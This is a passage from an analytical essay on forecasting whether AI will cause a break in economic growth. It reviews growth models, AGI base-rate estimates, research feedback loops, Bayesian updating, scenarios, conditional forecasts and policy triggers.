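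The weakest step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the assumption that better AI can't remove the bottlenecks. *Lab vs. Life*, a critique of their essay, contrasts Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about 20 years of development and road trials, with the chess program AlphaZero, which surpassed every human player after three hours of playing against itself. Fields that need real-world trials may change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But unlike electric motors, which couldn't help redesign the factories that used them, AI can help a new company organise its work around AI from the start.

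Slow growth at first is also compatible with very fast growth later. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares the economy to a chain whose weakest links are the tasks that people still do slowly. A simplified version of this idea shows what can happen. Suppose the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, AI makes the tasks it takes over almost free, and workers move to the remaining ones. Automating half of the tasks then doubles output, because twice as many people can work on each of the rest. If AI takes over another 3% of the original tasks each year and nothing else changes, the result is:

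| Year | Tasks automated | Output (start = 1) | Average yearly growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 1.4 | 3.6% |
| 20 | 60% | 2.5 | 5.8% |
| 30 | 90% | 10 | 14.9% |

The pace of automation stays constant, yet growth is four times as fast in the third decade as in the first. These rates cover most of the range in Anthropic's published scenarios, 2.4% to 15.4% a year, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). For comparison, broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. Jones, who took leave to work for Anthropic after finishing the paper, thinks the weak links could delay AI's main effects for decades, but that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all of them. So the fact that AI hasn't yet had a large effect on GDP is weak evidence against a later takeoff.

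### Farming, industry and the next growth era

Growth has accelerated when measured over thousands of years instead of a century. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the history of the world economy into eras, each with its own steady growth rate. The estimates below come from the version of the model that Hanson preferred in the paper's 2000 revision. The first row describes the growth of animal brains before there was an economy.

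| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140-fold | 9.2 so far |

Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by the size of the latest speed-up gives a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks. Dividing it by the size of the speed-up at the start of farming gives 1.3 weeks.

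Hanson dates the change by assuming that the industrial era will last for as many doublings as an earlier era. It would have ended in 1976 if it matched farming, or in 1996 if it matched hunting. If it matched the 16 doublings of brain size, it would end in 2072. Another way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

The doubling time of 6.3 years is doubtful, because the world economy has never doubled that fast. The model treats the slower growth so far as part of a long transition from farming to industry. The latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, and using that figure instead would raise the forecast from about 2 weeks to between 4 and 7 weeks.

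The number of eras matters far more. Hanson also fitted a version that splits the rise of industry into two smaller steps, the second of which was less than a fourfold speed-up. If the next speed-up were that small, the economy would double every four years, growing about 19% a year. The two versions fit the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, but their most extreme forecasts of the next doubling time differ by a factor of about 160.

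Hanson tested both versions on data up to 1900. The version with two steps predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because its estimated date for the transition to industry was 40 years later than the estimate from the full data. The test involved projecting a takeoff that had already begun, which is easier than predicting a new one.

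### Curves that reach infinity

Acceleration could also be continuous, with no separate eras. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates from data since 10,000 BCE that each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so the next would take 13, then 9, then 6. All future doublings together would take about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model, which adds random shocks and other influences on growth, gives a median date of 2047.

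Roodman doesn't take infinity literally, and interprets the result as a sign that growth is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. But forecasts from such curves have a poor record. The curve that Von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960 reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth has slowed a great deal since the 1960s. A similar curve that Hanson fitted to world output reached infinity in 2004.

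Roodman's date has also moved later. With data only up to 2000, the median was 2031, and 19 more years of data postponed it by 16 years. The expected recovery in the British productivity forecasts kept moving later in a similar way. Roodman's date also depends on which data are used. Another reconstruction of output up to 2000 gave 2022, and fitting the model to population instead of output gives 2175. A commenter who had built such a model concedes in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may add little to verbal argument.

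These failures are evidence against the predicted dates more than against the possibility of another acceleration. Davidson's Coefficient Giving report, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, argues that 120 years of steady growth is not enough evidence to rule one out. Steady growth is also hard to explain in theory, since a larger economy can fund more research, which should make it grow faster. The 2% growth that seems normal today could be a pause in a longer acceleration, but it has already continued past several dates when it was predicted to end.

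### Base rates for general AI

Davidson has also estimated when AI will be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost, which is one definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The estimate, published by Open Philanthropy in 2021, is based only on how long people have been trying to build AGI and how long comparable goals have taken, not on how capable AI systems are.

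Davidson treats each year since AI research began in 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI. After N years without AGI, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + m), where 1/m was the chance in the first year. Laplace's rule sets m to 2, which implies a 50% chance in the first year. Davidson considers that far too high for such an ambitious goal and prefers an m between 100 and 1,000, with about 300 as the central choice.

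By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so with m at 300 the chance for 2021 was 1/364. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379, or about 96%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 4%.

Davidson uses reference classes to choose m. For ambitious goals of well-funded research fields, he would give at least a 5% chance of success within 50 years, which corresponds to an m of about 1,000 or less. Technologies that transformed work and society suggest an upper limit on the chance. Perhaps two such changes, the farming and industrial revolutions, have happened in 10,000 years, which is 0.02% a year. But if such changes are more likely when technology is improving faster, the same two cases imply a chance of 0.8% to 2.5% for 1957. Counting by technological progress instead of years raises the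 estimate by a factor of about 40 to 125.

The definition of a trial matters almost as much. Davidson also counts each 4% increase in the number of AI researchers as a trial, or each 20% increase in the computing power used to develop AI. When these inputs grow quickly, several trials fit into a year. The chance of AGI by 2036 then varies as follows:

| What counts as a trial | m = 1,000, slow growth in inputs | m = 300, moderate growth | m = 100, fast growth | Higher first-trial chance, fast growth, failures before 2000 ignored |
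|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall estimate is 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. Some critics reject the whole framework. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that talking about a clear "first trial" makes no sense. Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that more realistic models gave similar results, and that the choice of inputs matters more than the form of the model.

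Small changes in starting assumptions can reverse the ranking of the rules. Laplace's rule gives AGI a 20% chance by 2036, the highest of the simple calculations with yearly trials. But if someone in 1956 had given a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and otherwise used Laplace's rule, the result would be very different. Under that rule, decades of failure are very unlikely if AGI is possible, so by 2020 this person would have been 92% sure that it was impossible and would have put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1.6%, according to a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*.

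Recent AI progress also has very little effect on the method's estimate. AI had not met Davidson's definition by the end of 2025, which adds five failures to the count from the end of 2020. With m at 300 and yearly trials, the chance of success over the following 16 years is 4.2% at both dates. Between them, AI systems went from struggling with school mathematics to winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Davidson intended the result only as a starting point to be adjusted with such evidence, so quoting it today as a forecast would misuse it.

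### When AI speeds up AI research

AI developers already use AI to write code and run experiments. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, then past progress is a poor guide to future progress, because people did most of the past research.

Such a feedback loop doesn't necessarily cause an explosion. Suppose AI does all the research and each round of improvement doubles the speed of research. The first round takes 12 months, but each new round needs more research than the last because the easy ideas have already been found.

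| Research needed for each round, relative to the last | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

In the top row, any number of rounds would fit into four years. In the bottom row, progress slows even though research keeps getting faster. People or scarce computer chips could also slow the loop. If people still have to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can become at most five times as fast.

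AI can make a base rate obsolete, as it has in mathematics. One of Davidson's reference classes was notable mathematical conjectures, whose history suggested a 6% chance of AGI by 2036. That history came from a time when people solved the conjectures. In 2026, AI solved hundreds of open problems within months, so forecasters could no longer use the old rate even to predict the next proof.

The most direct evidence for a loop in AI research is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled since late 2025. Even if AI's contribution to research, rather than a new training method, caused this speedup, a single doubling is compatible with all three rows of the table.

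There is also evidence that AI can't yet do all the work of research. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. They see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and those with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly. The mathematical results fit this pattern. If humans still have to choose research questions and judge messy results, AI could speed up research considerably without an explosion.

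The disagreement has narrowed somewhat. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself, and that such AI would still face external bottlenecks. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it arrived. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously and plan to measure progress towards it regularly.

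### How AI differs from earlier breaks

The historical comparisons involve very few cases. Hanson's preferred model has two changes of era since human populations began to spread. People remember them because they are the largest accelerations in history, and a more typical acceleration might be much smaller. The electricity comparison has a similar problem, because it uses technologies that people remember for their success. The historian Tooze (2026) adds in *Against historic normalization* that people tend to choose analogies with reassuring endings.

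AI's build-up is easier to observe than the build-up to many past breaks. Anyone can follow benchmark scores, revenue and spending on data centres, and visible preparation seemed to help specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons. But observers also need to know what the indicators imply. When Thomas Malthus published his theory of population in 1798, steam engines were already at work in British mines and mills, yet he argued that population growth would absorb any lasting gain in living standards. This had been roughly true for thousands of years, but it stopped being true in Britain within about half a century.

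Forecasters may therefore predict the technology well and its effects badly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of "What 2026 looks like", a scenario written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the AI 2027 forecasters. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but Kokotajlo conceded that its predictions about social effects had mostly pointed in the wrong direction. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the better record of forecasts close to the thing being measured, such as forecasts of COVID-19 deaths a week or two after cases.

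Methods that recover after a break also need conditions to settle down. Suppose growth rises from 5% a year to 10%, then 20%, then 40%. A forecaster who always repeats last year's growth rate will predict next year's output too low by 5%, then 8%, then 14%. These errors are far smaller than those from always predicting 5%, but they keep growing. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, forecasters will have time to correct their forecasts. If the economy doubled every few weeks, it could grow several million-fold in the year it takes to collect annual statistics.

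Governments and companies will also respond to forecasts of AI. In an epidemic, warnings mostly make people more cautious, which tends to reduce cases. Forecasts of rapid AI progress can either speed it up or slow it down, because investors who expect it pay for the chips that make it possible, while governments that fear it can restrict development. There are few past cases from which to estimate how large either response would be.

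### Two lessons from the same record

People who expect an AI takeoff often point out that forecasters miss breaks, and sceptics reply that most predicted breaks never come. Both can be right, as recession forecasts show. In their April forecasts for the following year, covering 63 countries, private-sector economists missed 97% of recessions, and 62% of the recessions they predicted never happened.

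To estimate the chance of a break, which neither percentage gives, a forecaster needs to know how much a prediction should change the odds. The chance of a recession was 11.7% overall, 38% when economists predicted one, and 11.4% when they predicted growth, so a prediction of growth was almost no evidence against a recession. If economists are equally bad at foreseeing an AI takeoff, the fact that most of them don't expect one is little evidence that it won't happen.

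A warning was more informative because it multiplied the odds of a recession by 4.7. If warnings of an AI takeoff were equally informative, someone who starts with a 1% chance should raise it to 4.5%, while someone who starts with 10% should raise it to 34%. The two would still disagree strongly. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that different starting beliefs, rather than beliefs about AI, may be why the two groups have failed to persuade each other.

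Nobody can calculate the equivalent of 4.7 for AI from the existing record. That would require a list of past predictions of economic or technological transformation, with dates and probabilities. The list would have to include failures, such as AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. But most old technology forecasts are too vague to score, and a list compiled from memory will favour famous successes and embarrassing mistakes.

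Evidence about AI itself could help sooner. If AI progress repeatedly sped up without new training methods, that would favour the feedback argument, especially if expert reviewers also began to accept research that AI agents had planned and carried out themselves. The electricity comparison would gain support if AI kept improving for years while drug approvals, construction and other work with external bottlenecks hardly sped up. GDP growth will probably be the last evidence to distinguish the two views, because in a weak-link economy it can stay ordinary for a decade while AI takes over nearly a third of the work.

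## Methods for forecasting through a possible break

Forecasters who can't tell whether a break has begun can give weight to both possibilities and adjust the weights as data arrive. The arithmetic is simple, but people tend to do it badly. Most of the other methods proposed for such periods have had few tests.

### Keeping two trends in play

Suppose a quantity has doubled every year, and there is a 30% chance that it now doubles twice a year. Ignoring noise, it will be 4 times as large after two years if the old trend continues and 16 times as large if growth has sped up. The median forecast is 4 times, because the old trend is more likely to continue than not. The mean is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 16, or 7.6 times.

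A forecaster who has to give a single number might assume 1.5 doublings a year, halfway between the trends, which gives 8 times. A company that builds capacity for that forecast will leave half of it idle if the old trend continues, or meet only half of the demand if the faster one takes hold. It can plan better if the forecast gives both outcomes and their probabilities.

Suppose there are 1.75 doublings in the first year, and the yearly figure has a standard deviation of half a doubling under either trend. The result is 1.5 standard deviations above the old trend's average and 0.5 below the faster trend's. If the yearly figures are normally distributed, this result is about 2.7 times as likely under the faster trend. Multiplying the prior odds of 30:70 by 2.7 gives odds of about 1.16, so the probability of the faster trend rises from 30% to about 54%.

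| Doublings in the first year | Chance of the faster trend, starting from 10% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 30% |
| 1.75 | 23% | 54% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 76% |

When the chance passes 50%, the median forecast of growth over the next year jumps from doubling to quadrupling, again leaving out noise. Fairly modest news can therefore cause a large change in a median forecast.

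This calculation, like the one for British productivity, ignores the possibility that the change is temporary. If one fast year tends to follow another, as Farmer and Lafond found for technology costs, a second fast year is weaker evidence of a lasting change than the formula implies.

People usually change their forecasts too little after a surprise. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's book, reports that surprised foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that the probabilities required, and hedgehogs by 19%. In the example above, a fox would move from 30% to about 44% and a hedgehog to about 35%. Few of Tetlock's experts considered, without being prompted, how likely an event would be if their own view of the world were wrong, which is the step that keeps a forecaster considering a second trend.

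### Frequent updates and leading indicators

In forecasting tournaments, people who update often tend to be more accurate. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people, lists frequent updating among the main predictors of accuracy. Expert forecasters typically make smaller but more frequent changes than other people, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025). Updating may not cause all of the improvement. Keen participants may both update more and research more, and anyone who revises a forecast shortly before the deadline has an easier question to answer.

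Updating doesn't guarantee agreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AI's impact by 2040, then asked again after nine months of rapid progress. The second time, 15% of participants had raised their forecast by more than one point on a ten-point scale, and 11% had lowered it by more than one point.

A leading indicator is a measure that usually moves before the quantity of interest. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) recommends following four kinds to judge which of several possible AI futures is under way: benchmark scores, investment in AI, adoption by businesses, and finally productivity and employment statistics. The indicators earlier in this list give more warning but are further removed from the economic effects that governments care about.

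An indicator's value depends on how often it gives false alarms. Suppose breaks happen in 5% of years, and an indicator gives a warning before 80% of breaks but also in 10% of the other years. The chance of a break after a warning is then 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. Forecasters can estimate these rates for recessions, but not yet for an AI transition.

The link between an indicator and the outcome it predicts can also change. COVID-19 cases predicted deaths well until vaccination changed the ratio between them. Similarly, benchmark scores could stop predicting useful work if companies train models to do well on the benchmarks.

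### Wider ranges and their cost

A wider range can help before anyone knows whether a break has happened, whereas robust statistical devices help after one. In the two-trend example, a forecaster who considers only the old trend would give a 95% range of 0.02 to 1.98 doublings for the first year. Allowing a 30% chance of the faster trend changes the range to 0.10 to 2.69, about a third wider. The table gives the expected score for each range, calculated the way the epidemic hubs score a single range. Lower scores are better.

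| 95% range | If the old trend continues | If the faster trend has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend only | 2.3 | 10.3 |
| Both trends | 2.9 | 3.3 |

The wider range worsens the score by about 0.5 points if nothing has changed and improves it by 7 points if the faster trend has begun. It is the better choice if the chance of the faster trend is above about 7%. The wider range can be less useful in practice than its score suggests, because it runs from almost no growth to more than sixfold growth, and some plans would fail at one end or the other.

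The range also has to extend in the right direction. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models the rising phase of simulated epidemics as unlabelled numbers. The models forecast cases up to 210 steps ahead and were not told that a public-health intervention would reverse the growth. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between general capability and accuracy. They were better at detecting exponential growth and raised the top of their ranges to follow it, but left the bottom almost unchanged. When growth was linear before the drop, more capable models made better forecasts, with a correlation of 0.61.

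The simulated epidemics all reversed, which favours cautious forecasts. But Merrill and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,339 US state-level measles seasons from 1928 to 1962 that they hadn't selected for severity. More capable models were better two weeks ahead and worse 16 to 20 weeks ahead. Their high upper limits helped in severe seasons but did more harm in the many ordinary ones. In the researchers' strategy-game test, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but made worse long-range forecasts of quantities, so a benchmark with only yes-or-no questions can miss the problem.

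Recognising that growth might end didn't always improve forecasts. In one test on Brazil's 1980s hyperinflation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Newer models may do better, but this result is a reason to ask an AI system for separate forecasts with and without a break instead of a single range.

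### Scenarios

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, often without a probability. Korinek's 2023 article describes three. In the first, AI raises productivity and displaced workers find new jobs. In the second, AI becomes able to do all human work within 20 years, and in the third, within five. Korinek gave each scenario a chance of more than 10%. In the Joint Vienna Institute presentation *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek changed the timeline of the fastest scenario to three to five years.

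The scenarios differ most in what happens to workers. In the economic model behind them, wages first rise in all three, then collapse in the two faster ones as machines become able to do every task. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh explain that wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. If automation is slow enough, wages can keep rising indefinitely.

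The scenarios are hard to score as forecasts. Giving each a probability of "more than 10%" leaves up to 70 percentage points unassigned, so almost any outcome would be consistent with them. Korinek intends them mainly for testing whether tax systems, welfare programmes and financial rules would cope in each case.

Few experiments have tested whether scenarios make forecasts more accurate, and the results are discouraging. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019), 68 business students forecast demand for six products from graphs of past sales. The researchers generated each series as random variation around an average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

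| Information given | Average distance from 125 |
|---|---|
| Past sales only | 16.9 |
| Past sales and two mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Past sales and two extreme scenarios | 23.4 |

Each pair contained one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario. Goodwin and colleagues think that students favoured whichever one matched the latest sales figure, so after a good week they believed the optimistic scenario and mistook noise for a lasting change. The scenarios didn't make students less overconfident either. In all three groups, nearly every student underestimated how much demand varied.

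No break occurred in these series, so the experiment measures how much scenarios harm forecasts in stable times, not whether they help people recognise a real change. The scenarios were also short, and the forecasters took no part in writing them. *Can Narrative‐Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?* (Goodwin and Wright, 2025) suggests that these features may help explain why there is little evidence that scenarios reduce bias. A review in *Supporting Judgment in Predictive Analytics* also reports mixed results and warns that scenarios can lead people to underestimate uncertainty.

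Scenarios may help more with decisions. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), researchers asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a tool that showed either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that worked across the full range of possible conditions. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

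### Forecasts conditional on AI progress

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one thing if another happens. It can separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what effects the improvement would have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI in 2030 can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people.

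The economists gave this rapid-progress scenario a 14% chance. Their median forecast for US growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year if it happened, compared with 2.5% unconditionally. Their 80% range for growth in the scenario ran from 1% to 7%. So even if they knew how capable AI would be in 2030, they would remain very unsure about its economic effects. They also expected growth far below the 30% a year that some economists use to define transformative AI.

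The survey also covered labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in 2025. The 2050 forecasts for each scenario come from HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*:

| AI progress by 2030 | Economists' probability | Forecast participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14% | 55.0% |

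Researchers can check such answers for consistency long before 2050. Weighting the three forecasts by their probabilities gives 57.6%, close to the economists' unconditional forecast of about 58%, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

### Conditional and causal questions for AI systems

An accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what a decision would cause. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a legislated pause in training the most advanced AI models. The model estimated a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion if the pause became law, and an 8% chance if it didn't. In the model's reasoning, the law was so unlikely (1.5%) that only a severe shock could bring it about, and the same shock could cause the damage, so the difference between the estimates was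 not a prediction that the pause itself would cause a disaster.

FutureSearch tries to avoid this by limiting its causal forecasts to cases where one person is about to make a hard-to-reverse decision and has supplied the relevant background. A grant-maker deciding whether to fund a project meets these conditions, but a legislature doesn't. The company judges the method mainly by reading the AI's reasoning, which gives weaker evidence than comparing its forecasts with results would.

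Alexander reports that AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test by the Forecasting Research Institute in about late 2025, and seemed not to fully understand what the condition meant. Experts at the institute think AI systems are still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expect gradual improvement. In November 2026 they were preparing a benchmark to measure the gap.

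Causal questions are harder to test because we can't observe what would have happened otherwise. The institute's researchers therefore use Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. They can save a game, change one thing, and replay it to see what difference the change makes. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, piloted this with two changes: switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold.

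In the republic test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.360 when forecasting the altered game, which is worse than always answering 50%. It scored 0.165 when the questions had conditional wording but no real change, so the wording alone doesn't explain the difference. The altered games may have been harder to predict. Lee and colleagues call this part of their work a demonstration.

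A larger version could test forecasts of breaks directly. Researchers could replay the same position hundreds of times and compare a forecast, such as a 10% chance of collapse, with how often collapse occurs. They could also include many more disasters than history offers. But the game has fixed rules and programmed opponents, while people change their behaviour when conditions change. Success in the game therefore wouldn't prove skill at forecasting an AI transition.

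### Decisions that don't need an accurate forecast

People who disagree about the chance of a break can sometimes still agree on what to do. If preparing for a break costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100, it is worth doing whenever the chance of the break is above 5%. Forecasters who put the chance at 10% and at 54% should both prepare. If preparing costs 40, only the second should, so the decision depends on whose forecast is used.

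Cheap preparations that governments can expand later are therefore attractive. Korinek suggests introducing a small basic income (a regular payment to everyone) that could grow if AI displaced many workers. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports similar ideas from an IMF exercise in which about 50 participants compared slow and fast adoption of AI. The ideas include welfare payments that can expand quickly and don't depend on having had a job, and better data on banks' exposure to AI. Both scenarios assumed that AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and physical work by the early 2030s, so the exercise didn't test these policies against a stall in AI progress.

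For expensive measures, governments can agree on a trigger in advance, such as a level of unemployment at which extra payments begin. Sceptics may accept one because they don't expect to pay for it. But any trigger will sometimes fire by mistake or fail to fire. In the two-trend example, a government could act if the first year's growth exceeded a chosen number of doublings:

| Trigger (doublings) | Fires if the faster trend has begun | Fires if the old trend continues |
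|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 93% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 1.75 | 69% | 7% |

Waiting for more data would reduce both kinds of mistake, but the response could come too late. Even if the trigger fires after one year and the response takes only another year, the quantity will have grown 16-fold on the faster trend by the time the response is in place.

A trigger can also be met for reasons other than AI. Suppose the United States agreed to expand payments to displaced workers once labour force participation fell below 60%. The economists forecast that it will be below that level by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, partly because the population is ageing. Lowering the trigger to 57% would avoid this, but it would delay the payments if AI progress is rapid. In that scenario, the economists expect participation to fall to 59.1% by 2030 and 55% by 2050. If it fell steadily between those dates, the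 payments wouldn't start until about 2040.
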